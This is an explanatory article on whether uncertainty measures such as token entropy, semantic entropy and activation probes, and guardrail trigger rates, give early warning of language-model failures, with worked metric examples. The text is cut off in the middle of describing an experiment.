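# Uncertainty spikes and guardrail activations as early warnings of failure in deployed language models

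## What are these two signals, and what counts as a warning?

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time. Companies run these models as chat assistants, coding tools and agents, which carry out long tasks by calling other software. Researchers and vendors have proposed two signals as early warnings that an answer or a task is about to go wrong. Both are available while the model is still working. The first is how unsure the model is about what to write next, calculated from its own probabilities. The second is how often the safety filters around the model, known as guardrails, flag or block something.

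### Next-token probabilities and entropy

A language model generates text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At each step, the model takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software running the model picks one, usually at random in proportion to the probabilities, and adds it to the text. The model then computes new probabilities for the next position.

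Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability at one position. The formula, as *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) gives it, is

$$H(p) = -\sum_v p(v)\,\log p(v),$$

where the sum runs over all tokens *v*. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Suppose the vocabulary held only four tokens. If the probabilities are (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01), the dominant token contributes about 0.030 and each of the others about 0.046, for a total of about 0.17 nats. If all four tokens have probability 0.25, the entropy is ln 4, or about 1.39 nats, the highest value four tokens allow. (Some papers use base-2 logarithms, which turn the same two values into 0.24 and 2 bits, so figures from different papers may not be comparable.)

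Entropy measures only how widely a model spreads its probability. A model that splits its probability evenly among four good synonyms scores 1.39, while one that puts 0.97 on a wrong digit scores 0.17. Whether high entropy goes along with error therefore has to be tested by experiment. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, *REWIND* (2026) reports an average token entropy of 0.177 for correct answers and 0.371 for incorrect ones. The second figure is about double the first, but both are near the confident end of the four-token example.

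Token entropy is one of several uncertainty signals. Others use the probability of the chosen token alone or the agreement among repeated answers. An uncertainty spike is a sharp rise in measured uncertainty above its recent level, and anyone reporting one has to state the rule used to identify it.

### Guardrails

A guardrail is a rule, a classifier or a second model that checks what goes into a language model, what comes out, or what an agent is about to do. OpenAI's developer guide *Guardrails and human review* gives the example of a company that doesn't want its customer-support agent to do math homework. A small model first checks whether each request asks for help with math homework. If it does, the main model never starts. The guide also describes guardrails on the final output and on the calls an agent makes to outside tools.

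Microsoft, in the documentation for its Foundry platform, lists four places for a check: the user's input, the call an agent proposes to send to a tool, the content the tool returns, and the final output. For models, a guardrail can either annotate risky content or annotate and block it. The operator chooses how severe the content must be before the guardrail flags it. A guardrail activation, in what follows, means one occasion on which a guardrail flags or blocks something. (It has nothing to do with the internal activations of a neural network, which are the numbers inside the model.)

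A guardrail activation depends on the operator's settings as well as the danger, and it can be a mistake. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) reports results for a guardrail that scores each prompt for harmfulness and rejects those above a threshold. A language model answered 527 of 720 harmful prompts without the guardrail and 17 with the threshold at 0.50. The guardrail also rejected 24 prompts from a comparison set of harmless ones.

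Better engineering can reduce such mistakes but can't eliminate them for every policy. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for a model able to produce any finite string, a guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the policy. For some policies, no such algorithm exists. The proof doesn't establish how often errors occur in practice, which operators need to know.

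### Why anyone would watch a proxy

Watching the failures themselves would be better, but they come to light slowly. After deployment, the labels that would show whether outputs were right are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable", according to an earlier paper quoted by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards institute NIST.

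Paying people to read the output does not fully solve this. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) had a model write 200 stories containing 1,000 deliberate contradictions. They hired two professional novelists to look for the contradictions, and the novelists found 171.

A fault that affects a whole service can also run for weeks before anyone identifies the cause. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a month spent investigating complaints that the company's coding tool was giving worse answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) says the complaints lasted six weeks. Three unrelated product changes, each affecting a different slice of traffic, had caused the problem, and the company had fixed all three by April 20, 2026. The year before, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*,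 an infrastructure bug introduced on August 5 affected about 0.8% of requests to one model, and two more bugs followed later that month. Willison (2025) quotes the company's admission that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", in part because the model often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

Token entropy, by contrast, is available as soon as the model has computed its probabilities, and a guardrail returns its result during the request, so either signal might stand in for the missing labels. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest version of this approach. A monitor reads an imperfect signal step by step and raises an alarm the first time the signal crosses a fixed threshold. The system can then halt the run, pass it to a stronger checker or call in a person.

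High uncertainty could warn of failure because a model with little basis for its next step should spread its probability over many continuations. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) offers some support for this, reporting sharp entropy spikes in the segments where a chain of reasoning first goes wrong. But a model can also be wrong when its uncertainty is low. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) found that failing programs often stay in regions of low uncertainty, and Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, describe agents' mistakes as occurring "early, confidently, and irreversibly".

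Even where entropy rises, it may rise too late to warn anyone. Li and colleagues call entropy "an actionable early-warning signal" because they found it 12% and 19% higher, for two models, in contradictory passages than in the stories as a whole. They measured it within those passages, so the result shows that uncertainty accompanies this kind of error, but not whether it rose beforehand.

Guardrail activations could serve as early warnings if they record near misses. A user trying to extract something harmful may fail a few times before succeeding, and an agent that has drifted off its task may attempt a forbidden action before it does any damage. In such cases, activations should become more frequent before the failure. DevX, a site for software developers, asserts that the earliest signs of failing guardrails "appear long before a serious incident", and the monitoring vendor Future AGI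 calls drift in measures such as the refusal rate "the leading indicator" of trouble after a model update. Neither offers data. Some failures will also trigger no activation, because a guardrail reacts only to the risks its operator configured. A fluent wrong answer to an innocent question is one example. And an activation may not be followed by a failure, since a successful block may end the trouble.

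Both arguments are conjectures, then, and they need testing separately for each kind of failure.

### What can fail, and when an alarm comes

Four kinds of failure matter here, and the simplest is a wrong answer. In Schirmer and colleagues' tests on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 got 10% of its answers wrong and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model got 74% wrong.

A repetition loop is a run in which the model repeats a phrase or pattern until it reaches its length limit. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) counted loops in 3.2% to 8.6% of test responses from three small open models, and in roughly 1% or less of responses to two types of prompt they had kept out of training.

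A failed agent task is a run that ends without reaching its goal, perhaps after dozens of tool calls. Harmful output covers toxic text and compliance with malicious requests.

One signal may not behave the same way across all four. De Negri and colleagues point out that once a model is repeating itself in a loop, it predicts the next token with high confidence, so entropy falls. An alarm built to catch spikes would miss this drop.

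The four also differ in whether researchers can identify the onset, the point where the failure starts. De Negri and colleagues place the onset of a loop at the first token of its first cycle, before a reader could tell that anything would repeat. For agent tasks, researchers often know only that the run failed, so they can measure an alarm's timing only against the end of the run.

Once the onset of a failure is known, De Negri and colleagues distinguish three things an alarm can do. Suppose a run of 1,000 tokens goes wrong at token 600. An alarm at token 1,000 classifies a finished run. An alarm at token 700 detects a failure under way, which may still leave time to prevent 300 tokens of nonsensical or harmful output. An alarm at token 450 is an early warning, the only one of the three that leaves time to act before the failure begins. If nobody has marked an onset, the nearest equivalent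 to an early warning is an alarm well before the end of a failing run.

A flag raised after the first error is detection rather than early warning, even if much of the run remains. Schirmer and colleagues found that their simplest monitors flagged wrong mathematical answers after about half of the solution steps. If the first bad step came a third of the way through, a flag at the halfway point would be detection.

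All of this concerns single runs, but an operator can also monitor a whole service by tracking the trigger rate, which is the share of requests, conversations or steps on which a guardrail activates. Monitoring products already plot this rate. Grafana, for example, tracks how often guards allow and deny requests and which rules fire most. An operator can respond to an alarm on one run by stopping that run, but a jump in the trigger rate from 2% to 4% shows only that something has changed, which could be the model, the users or the guardrail itself.

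### Counting hits and false alarms

The small example below uses invented numbers to illustrate the standard measures. A monitor gives each of 100 runs a score that can rise as the run proceeds, and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold.

| | Alarm | No alarm | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing runs | 8 (5 before onset, 3 after) | 2 | 10 |
| Healthy runs | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| All runs | 17 | 83 | 100 |

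- The base rate is the share of all runs that fail: 10 of 100, or 10%.
- The detection rate is the share of failing runs that set off an alarm: 8 of 10, or 80%. Other names for it are recall and power.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of healthy runs that set off an alarm: 9 of 90, or 10%.
- Precision is the share of alarms that belong to a failing run: 8 of 17, or 47%.

Precision is the share of alarms that turn out to be real for the person answering them. It can be poor even when the false-alarm rate seems acceptable, especially when failures are rare. If we count only the five alarms that came before the onset of failure, the monitor warned of half the failures.

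Operators usually need to limit false alarms, so they can fix a false-alarm budget before deployment and set the threshold to fit it. De Negri and colleagues use a separate set of runs to find the lowest threshold that keeps the share of healthy runs with an alarm within budget. A 5% budget on the 90 healthy runs above would allow four false alarms. The invented monitor raised nine, so its threshold would have to go up, which might also eliminate some of its eight hits.

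Lead time is how far the first alarm precedes the failure. Say the five early alarms came 400, 220, 150, 60 and 20 tokens before the onset, and the three late ones came 30, 80 and 300 tokens after it. The median lead is 150 tokens for the five early alarms and 40 for all eight, counting late alarms as negative leads. De Negri and colleagues include both early and late alarms in the median, so a monitor's figure can't be improved by leaving out the late ones.

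AUROC, the most common measure in this literature, does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen failing run's highest score exceeds that of a randomly chosen healthy run. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The example contains 10 × 90 = 900 such pairs. The table shows that the failing run scores higher in 648 of them (8 failing runs above the threshold × 81 healthy runs below it) and lower in 18 (2 failing runs below × 9 healthy runs above). In the remaining 234 pairs, both runs are on the same side of the threshold, so the table doesn't show which scores higher. If the failing run does in 162 of them, AUROC is 810/900, or 0.90.

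That calculation ignores when the score rose. De Negri and colleagues show this with a deliberately useless monitor that fires only when a response hits the length limit. Since every loop runs to the limit, the monitor reaches an AUROC of at least 0.9988 on all three models and a detection rate of 100%, but it never fires before a loop begins.

Hospitals have had the same problem with the Epic Sepsis Model, which predicts a dangerous reaction to infection. De Negri and colleagues cite a study in which the model's AUROC was 0.87 over all predictions. It was 0.62 on predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, on those made before clinicians had ordered a first test or treatment.

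## How is a model's uncertainty measured while it runs, and what is a spike?

The measures above work for any score a monitor can read from a run. Researchers get uncertainty scores from next-token probabilities, the model's stated confidence, disagreement among several answers to the same question, or the model's internal activations.

| Signal | What the operator needs | Extra cost | Readable before the answer is finished? |
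|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | Probabilities for the whole vocabulary | Almost none | Yes, at every token |
| Negative log-probability, perplexity | Probability of each chosen token | Almost none | Yes, at every token |
| Stated confidence | The text only | One short question and reply | Yes, if the system stops to ask |
| Semantic entropy | Several complete answers and a model to compare them | Roughly ten times the cost of one answer | No |
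| Activation probe | Internal activations, plus labelled failures for training | Almost none for the simplest kind | Yes, at every token |

### Token probabilities

Token entropy depends on a setting called temperature. The software divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so a low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely token. De Negri and colleagues compute entropy at temperature 1 even though their models generate text at 0.7. Dong, Mao and colleagues (2025) use the generation temperature in *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization*. The four-token example with probabilities (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) has an entropy of 0.17 nats at temperature 1 and about 0.003 at temperature 0.5, so a threshold tuned at one setting won't work at the other.

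Negative log-probability looks only at the token the software picked. If $r_t$ is the token at position *t* and $p_t$ the model's distribution there, it is

$$u_t = -\log p_t(r_t).$$

In the same example, the negative log-probability $u_t$ is 0.03 nats if the software picks the most likely token and 4.6 nats if it picks one of the 1% tokens. The entropy is 0.17 nats in both cases because it averages $u_t$ over all the tokens the software might have picked, weighted by their probabilities. Negative log-probability is therefore noisier, but it needs only one number per token.

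Perplexity is the exponential of the mean negative log-probability:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t\Big).$$

A perplexity of 2 means the model was, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI's developer guide *using logprobs* suggests using perplexity to compare the model's confidence in its responses to different prompts.

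A monitor has to combine these per-token readings somehow. The mean over the whole answer hides short episodes: in a 1,000-token answer with a typical entropy of 0.2, a 20-token passage at 2 nats raises the mean by less than 0.04. The maximum catches the passage, but it can never come back down, and a long healthy answer has more chances to reach a high value than a short one. A sliding window is a compromise, averaging over only the last *S* tokens:

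$$\bar H_t = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{j=t-S+1}^{t} H_j.$$

The length of the window can determine whether the monitor works. De Negri and colleagues looked for repetition loops by flagging text with unusually low windowed entropy. On the Apertus model, with false alarms limited to 1%, an 8-token window flagged practically none of the looping text. A 256-token window flagged 67% of it, and a 2,048-token window flagged 37%. Healthy answers also contain 8-token stretches of near-certainty, so no threshold could separate them from looping text with the shortest window.

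### Confidence stated in words

The simplest method is to ask the model how likely it is to be right. This works with any model that returns text, and an agent system can ask between steps. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park et al., 2026) rates the overhead as negligible but points out that the method has no theoretical basis, because nothing ties the number a model writes to the probabilities behind its answer. The paper also argues that stated confidence becomes inflated in long agent tasks, as the agent's context fills with noisy material.

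Lin and colleagues tested agents using four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. They compared the agents' stated confidence with a baseline that used only the current step number. Stated confidence is meant to reflect what is happening in the task, yet it did not consistently beat this baseline.

### Disagreement among repeated answers

Token-level measures count differences in wording as uncertainty. A model asked for the capital of France might begin with "Paris", "It's" or "The", and the entropy at that position will be high even if every continuation names the same city. Semantic entropy measures uncertainty over meanings instead.

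1. Sample several answers to the same question, typically ten.
2. Compare the answers using a second model that judges whether one statement implies another. If two answers imply each other, put them in the same group.
3. Estimate the probability of each meaning, either by adding up the probabilities of the answers in its group or simply by taking the group's share of the samples.
4. Apply the entropy formula to the groups: $-\sum_c P(c)\log P(c)$, where *c* runs over the meanings.

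Suppose seven of ten answers name one city and three name another. The first group contributes 0.7 × 0.357 = 0.25 and the second 0.3 × 1.204 = 0.36, for a total of 0.61 nats. The total would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning and 2.30 if each had a different one. If the seven and three answers were all worded differently, entropy computed over exact strings would also be 2.30, but most of it would come from phrasing.

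*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) made the method widely known. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy that ignored meaning. The method is meant to detect arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next, but a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times gets a semantic entropy of 0.

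Later work has mostly tried to estimate uncertainty without sampling many answers. In 2024, Kossen and colleagues trained probes to estimate semantic entropy from the internal activations of a single answer, which removes nearly all of the extra computation. The same year, Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter reported that the negative log-probability of one answer, generated by always taking the most likely token, could match or beat methods that need many samples. Sampling more answers may therefore be unnecessary even when there is time to do it.

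Comparing repeated answers is usually impractical for early warning, because the comparison in step 2 needs complete statements and half an answer may not yet assert anything. To get a reading partway through, the system would have to finish the answer ten times from that point. Doing this every 50 tokens in a 1,000-token answer would generate about 95,000 extra tokens. The problem is worse for agents, since finishing a task ten times could mean booking ten flights unless the system has a simulated copy of the outside world. Resampling only the agent's next action takes less computation, but it measures disagreement about that action, not about how the task will end. Oh and colleagues consider consistency methods infeasible for long agent tasks because they require too much computation.

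### Activation probes

As a model processes each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers, the internal activations. An activation probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. In the version De Negri and colleagues use,

$$s_t = \sigma\big(w^\top \mathrm{LN}(h_t) + b\big),$$

where $h_t$ is the activation vector at one layer, LN rescales it, *w* and *b* are the learned weights and offset, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1.

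To train the probe, De Negri and colleagues sampled responses from three models, ten for each of 1,701 training prompts, and had a language model mark where each repetition loop began. This gave them 567 to 1,668 loops per model. They labelled tokens as positive starting 256 tokens before each loop began, so that the probe would learn to respond before any repetition was visible. They trained the probe to predict these labels on text around the start of each loop and on random stretches of healthy responses. They repeated this at nearly every layer and used separate validation data to choose among the resulting probes. The best layer for the simple probe was 15 for two of the models and 5 for the third, so the choice does not carry over reliably from one model to another.

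This simple kind is a frozen probe. It reads activations that the model computes anyway, so running it takes almost no extra compute. An adapted probe also trains small changes to the layers below it. The model that writes the text must stay unchanged, so the system has to run those layers a second time with the changes applied. The adapted probes flagged more of the text just before a loop, but the adaptation barely raised the share of loops with a first alarm before the onset.

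A probe trained this way predicts one kind of failure, and its score doesn't necessarily track uncertainty. Other probes are meant to measure uncertainty more directly. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* describes one that uses eleven geometric features of how the activations change from layer to layer. It was better than the model's highest token probability for deciding which answers to withhold, especially where that probability was most misleading.

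### Which providers return token probabilities?

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can read all of these signals. Customers of the leading closed models can read only what the provider returns, and these providers increasingly return no token probabilities.

Google used to offer log-probabilities. Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* shows developers how to request between 1 and 20 alternatives for each token. In the Google developer forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user reports that the feature worked on preview versions of Gemini 3 and 3.1 Pro until the service began rejecting the requests. The removal seems to have been deliberate. J_Kvt asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* whether this was a bug, and was told that the service was working as intended and that log-probabilities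 "are no longer returned for 3.X models".

OpenAI's support for log-probabilities is less consistent. Users in the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* reported that they could get the log-probability of each chosen token from GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4, but that requesting two or more alternatives per position caused server errors on 5.2 and, at first, on 5.4. The sample calls turn off the model's reasoning, the working-out it does before it answers, and an error message quoted in the thread reads "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". A user in another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, got an empty list whenever the model had to answer in a fixed data format, which is how many automated systems use it.

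According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* documentation page, reasoning in this newer model can be set from "low" to "max" but can't be switched off. If OpenAI still withholds token probabilities when reasoning is on, customers can't get them from this model. As of 2025, Anthropic's interface had no option for returning them.

Even when a provider returns 20 alternative tokens, a customer can calculate only part of the entropy, because the rest of the vocabulary is missing. This partial total understates the true entropy, most of all when the model is very unsure. Many customers are left with stated confidence, which is unreliable, and repeated sampling, which is too slow. Providers can still compute all of these measures.

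### Rules for identifying a spike

Even with full access, a monitor needs a rule for deciding which rises in uncertainty count as spikes. The simplest rule is a fixed threshold of, say, 1.5 nats. It ignores the model's earlier uncertainty, so a model whose uncertainty is always somewhat high will trigger it constantly.

Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *EDIS*, define two kinds of spike relative to earlier values. (The name stands for Entropy Dynamics Instability Score.) A burst spike is a rise over a window of *w* tokens:

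$$B = \text{number of positions } t \text{ where } H_t - H_{t-w} > 1.36.$$

A rebound spike is a rise from the lowest entropy so far in the answer:

$$R = \text{number of positions } t \text{ where } H_t - \min(H_1,\dots,H_{t-1}) > 1.33.$$

The final score averages the two counts and multiplies the result by one plus the variance of the entropy:

$$\text{EDIS} = \frac{B + R}{2}\,\big(1 + \mathrm{Var}(H)\big).$$

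For example, suppose *w* is 2 and six tokens have entropies of 0.2, 0.05, 0.1, 0.9, 1.8 and 0.1. The fifth token is a burst spike because its entropy is 1.7 above the third token's. It is also a rebound spike because its entropy is 1.75 above the earlier low of 0.05. No other token meets either condition. Each count is therefore 1, the variance is 0.41, and the score is 1.41.

The formulas are looser than their descriptions. Zhu and colleagues describe a burst as a steady rise over consecutive tokens, but the rule compares only the two ends of the window, so a sudden jump at the last token also counts. The rebound rule has a bigger problem because its running minimum can only fall, and most answers soon contain a token where the model's uncertainty is close to zero. From then on the minimum is also close to zero, and the rule amounts to a fixed threshold of about 1.33 nats. Zhu and colleagues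 also give no value for *w*, so nobody can reproduce the burst count exactly, and they warn that the settings need retuning for each new model.

Zhu and colleagues designed EDIS to rank finished answers, and wrong answers tend to score higher. A system could instead keep a running total during generation, but the total grows with length, so the system would need different thresholds at token 100 and token 1,000.

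The same paper tries a cruder rule that counts a spike whenever entropy rises or falls by more than 0.7 from one token to the next. This rule finds three spikes in the six tokens above, two where entropy rises and one where it falls. Spike counts from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same rule.

A cumulative-sum test, usually called CUSUM, looks for a lasting change. It keeps a running total of how far the signal exceeds a reference value *k*, never lets the total fall below zero, and raises an alarm when it reaches a limit *h*:

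$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + x_t - k).$$

Let $x_t$ be token entropy, with *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 2. A single token at 1.8 among neighbours at 0.2 raises the running total to 1.3, which then falls back to zero without triggering an alarm. Five consecutive tokens at 0.9 add 0.4 each, so the total reaches 2 and triggers an alarm at the fifth. A fixed threshold of 1.5 on token entropy would flag the isolated token and miss the sustained rise.

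The signal that goes into the test matters more than accumulating it over tokens. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) applies this theory to claims that a source document does not support. In theory, the best input is the log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the latest evidence fits "the model is hallucinating" than "the model is faithful". Itkin estimates that with a perfect version of this ratio, the average delay after the onset could be as short as 1.3 tokens. The best real detectors caught fewer than a third of onsets, and took 11 to 13 tokens to detect those. A simple linear detector took 31 tokens. Most of the improvement over it came from a better score for each token, not from accumulation.

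*Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) gives an example of a bad input for a monitor. It tested a monitor that accumulates $\log p_t(r_t) + H_t$, the difference between a token's log-probability and the expected log-probability under the model's own distribution. When a model samples from that distribution, the difference averages zero whether or not the text is sensible. During a confident loop, both terms are close to zero. On artificial token streams built to isolate this effect, the monitor raised alarms on 63% of the healthy streams and caught 42% of the confident loops.

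Itkin's limit on false alarms, one per 100 healthy tokens on average, is also loose when counted per answer. An answer in this data has about 120 tokens, so if each token had an independent 1% chance of setting off a false alarm, about 70% of healthy answers would set off at least one. Holding false alarms to 1% of healthy answers would require a rate closer to one in 10,000 per token. Comparing detectors therefore requires checking whether each paper reports false alarms per token or per answer.

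Requiring the signal to stay high for some time can reduce false alarms. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) tried to predict loops in reasoning models by running a cumulative-sum test on an activation probe's scores, one sentence at a time. They raised an alarm only if the total stayed above its limit for several consecutive sentences. For one 7-billion-parameter model, this requirement cut the false-alarm rate from 44% to 24%, but the share of loops predicted also fell, from 82% to 74%. Across the eight models tested, the false-alarm rate with the requirement was still between 24% and 34%.

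### Harmless spikes

Spikes are common even in correct answers. Zhu and colleagues used the 0.7 rule and counted an average of 49 spikes in each correct solution from a small mathematics model. Some spikes occur where the text could naturally continue in different directions. For example, Duan and colleagues list words such as "But" and "Wait" as typical high-entropy tokens, and a reasoning model may use these words to start a new line of thought.

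Tool calls are another source of uncertainty in agents. Dong and colleagues measured entropy in two kinds of agent, one using a search engine and the other running Python code. Entropy rose sharply in the first 10 to 50 tokens after each tool call, often above its level at the start of the task, and rose more after a search than after a calculation. The researchers attribute the rise to the difference between a tool's output and the text the model has been writing, which they say is greater for long, varied search results than for the numbers a program returns.

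This small pilot study did not separate successful tasks from failed ones. Still, entropy routinely rose after tool calls, so a rise can't by itself indicate a fault. Dong and colleagues developed a training method that has the agent try extra continuations where entropy rises after a tool call. It outperformed standard methods with half as many tool calls during training.

Requiring a rise to persist doesn't remove these spikes, because a rise lasting 50 tokens meets that requirement. The cumulative-sum test above, which ignored a single token at 1.8, would fire within five tokens if a search result pushed entropy up to 0.9. It is better to compare the tokens after a tool call with the same stretch in healthy runs, using a separate baseline for each tool. Switching the monitor off after every tool call would stop the false alarms, but the monitor would then be off when an agent is most likely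 to misread a result.

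## Do wrong answers come with raised uncertainty?

For single answers, the wrong ones usually do come with raised uncertainty. The cleanest evidence compares right and wrong answers to the same question, which rules out question difficulty as the cause of a gap in entropy. *REWIND* made this comparison with 20 answers per question. On questions that drew both right and wrong answers, the wrong ones had higher mean entropy 88% of the time. Their mean entropy was at least 70% higher on 56% of these mixed questions.

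Detecting errors is harder for a monitor, which has only one answer and no correct answer to compare it with. Across individual responses, mean token entropy had an AUROC of 0.746. *REWIND* also tested the two simplest measures of a spike: the highest entropy at any token and the largest rise from one token to the next. Both were higher on average in wrong answers, but neither ranked answers as well as the mean did.

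### Does counting spikes help?

Counting spikes more carefully may work better. Zhu and colleagues tested EDIS, their score based on burst and rebound spikes, on 26,356 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model. The problems came from four sets, ranging from grade-school arithmetic (GSM8K) to a hard high-school competition (AIME24). EDIS had an AUROC of 0.804, compared with 0.673 for mean entropy.

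The gap was widest among the answers that appeared least uncertain. Of the tenth with the lowest EDIS, 91% were right, compared with 61% of the tenth with the lowest mean entropy.

Their cruder rule, which counts every change in uncertainty of more than 0.7 between neighbouring tokens, also separates right from wrong solutions. The small mathematics model averaged 82 such spikes in wrong solutions and 49 in right ones. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a more capable model, the averages were 134 and 37. The standard deviation for that model's wrong solutions was 146, larger than the average, so some must contain several hundred spikes while many others contain few.

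One reason to discount these results somewhat is answer length. EDIS grows with the length of an answer, and wrong answers tend to be longer. Mean entropy is averaged over the answer's length, so some of EDIS's advantage over it may come from length alone.

Pooling results across problem sets and temperatures could also make an uncertainty score look better than it is. The model got roughly a third of its answers right on three of the problem sets and about 7% on AIME24. Its accuracy also fell at high temperature, from 44% at a temperature of 0.2 to 24% at 1.0 on GSM8K. A score that merely rose on hard problems and at high temperatures would do well on the pooled data, even if it didn't separate right answers from wrong ones on any given problem.

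EDIS also did not beat mean entropy on every test set. Zhu and colleagues, who tested only on mathematics, had the model generate many candidate answers and then weighted a vote among them by either EDIS or mean entropy. With the largest pool of answers, voting by EDIS gave the right answer 60.6% of the time overall, compared with 50.9% for mean entropy. On AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, mean entropy did better, by 60.8% to 55.8%, a difference of about two problems.

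Zhu and colleagues report that EDIS was 14 times higher for a wrong answer than for a right one, while mean entropy was only 3.6 times higher. These ratios compare only two answers, chosen as an illustration. The wrong one is an easy case because it contains Thai characters and a stray word fragment in the middle of an English solution. The differences between right and wrong answers are much smaller in the averages over whole sets of answers.

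Another approach is to check whether entropy falls during a solution, rather than count spikes. In *ERR+* (2026), the running mean of entropy in correct solutions dropped after an initial period of exploration and stayed low, while in incorrect solutions it fell less sharply. This fits the idea that a model has little uncertainty left once it has found a workable approach. These curves are averages, though, and entropy in a single correct solution can take a long time to settle.

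*Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) compared correct answers within groups of 16 answers to the same competition problem. Mean entropy was 0.03 to 0.07 higher in the longer correct answers than in the shortest one, depending on the problem set. The gap between wrong and right answers in *REWIND* was 0.19. The models differ, so the comparison is rough, but longer correct answers seem to show some of the raised entropy found in wrong ones.

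### Factual questions

On factual questions, the entropy of individual tokens is a poor predictor of wrong answers, and disagreement in meaning between sampled answers is a better one. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-Based Uncertainty* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared several signals on three older open models and four question sets, with ten sampled answers per question. The table gives the average AUROC for each model.

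| Model | Token entropy, adjusted for length | Semantic entropy | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

On biomedical questions, token entropy from the smaller Llama model scored 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, where semantic entropy scored 0.84.

Effective rank is Wang and colleagues' own measure. It takes the internal activations from the ten answers, stacks them into a matrix and asks how many different directions they point in. If $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the matrix, which measure how far it stretches along each direction, then

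$$p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

Ten identical vectors give an effective rank of 1. Ten vectors of equal length at right angles to each other give 10.

Semantic entropy compares the text of the answers and effective rank compares activations, yet their scores are within about 0.005 of each other on every model. If better methods could find many more errors, the scores of two methods this different would probably differ more. More likely, both detect the errors that vary from sample to sample and miss the rest.

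### Spikes in models that write all positions at once

The most striking link between spikes and errors comes from a different kind of model, the diffusion-style language model. It starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over many steps, in any order. At each step it predicts all the blanks at once, keeps a few of the predictions and leaves the other positions blank for the next step. *Rethinking in Spikes* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied models of this kind that answer questions about images.

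The uncertainty signal is the average entropy over the positions that are still blank, which normally falls as the text fills in. A step counts as a spike when the change in this average is more than one standard deviation above the mean of the changes in the preceding steps. In two models, LLaDA-V and Dream-VL, about 80% of hallucinated tokens fell in the spike region. Most spikes came in the first half of the process (71% for one model and 62% for the other), when the model had little text to use as context.

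A further test suggests why. These models usually keep the predictions they are most confident in. Xu and colleagues made LLaDA-V choose which ones to keep at random instead. Doing this at a random 10% of steps clearly hurt accuracy, but doing it only at spike steps made almost no difference. So at a spike, choosing by confidence works about as well as choosing at random.

The 80% is a detection rate, counted in tokens, and it leaves precision open. Suppose an answer has 256 tokens, one committed per step, and 10 of them are hallucinated. If changes in entropy followed a bell curve, the rule would flag about 16% of steps, or 41. Eight of the ten hallucinated tokens would be among them, along with 33 sound ones, for a precision of about 20%. (The 10 and the bell curve are invented, and Xu and colleagues describe spikes as rare, so the real precision could be better.)

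It's also unclear how much of this carries over to ordinary models, which write from left to right. The signal here is uncertainty about all the text still to come, whereas an ordinary model's token entropy covers only the next token.

### Two ways of going wrong

*REWIND* hints that uncertainty may be least informative where a model is weakest. Its 20 answers per question allow questions to be sorted by how often the model got them right. Wrong answers had high entropy on questions the model usually got right, and lower entropy on questions it usually got wrong.

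*How Language Models Fail* (Thoria, Jafari et al., 2026) proposes that this reflects two processes. In *persistent uncertainty*, the model never settles on an approach. Uncertainty accumulates over the whole answer, so a monitor works best if it reads to the end. In *committed failure*, the model commits to a wrong approach early. The rest of the answer follows smoothly from the mistake, so the later tokens provide little information about whether the answer is right, and including them makes detection worse.

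They tested this as follows.

1. They generated one step-by-step answer to each question and recorded the token probabilities.
2. They computed five signals at each token, including entropy and the gap between the two most likely tokens.
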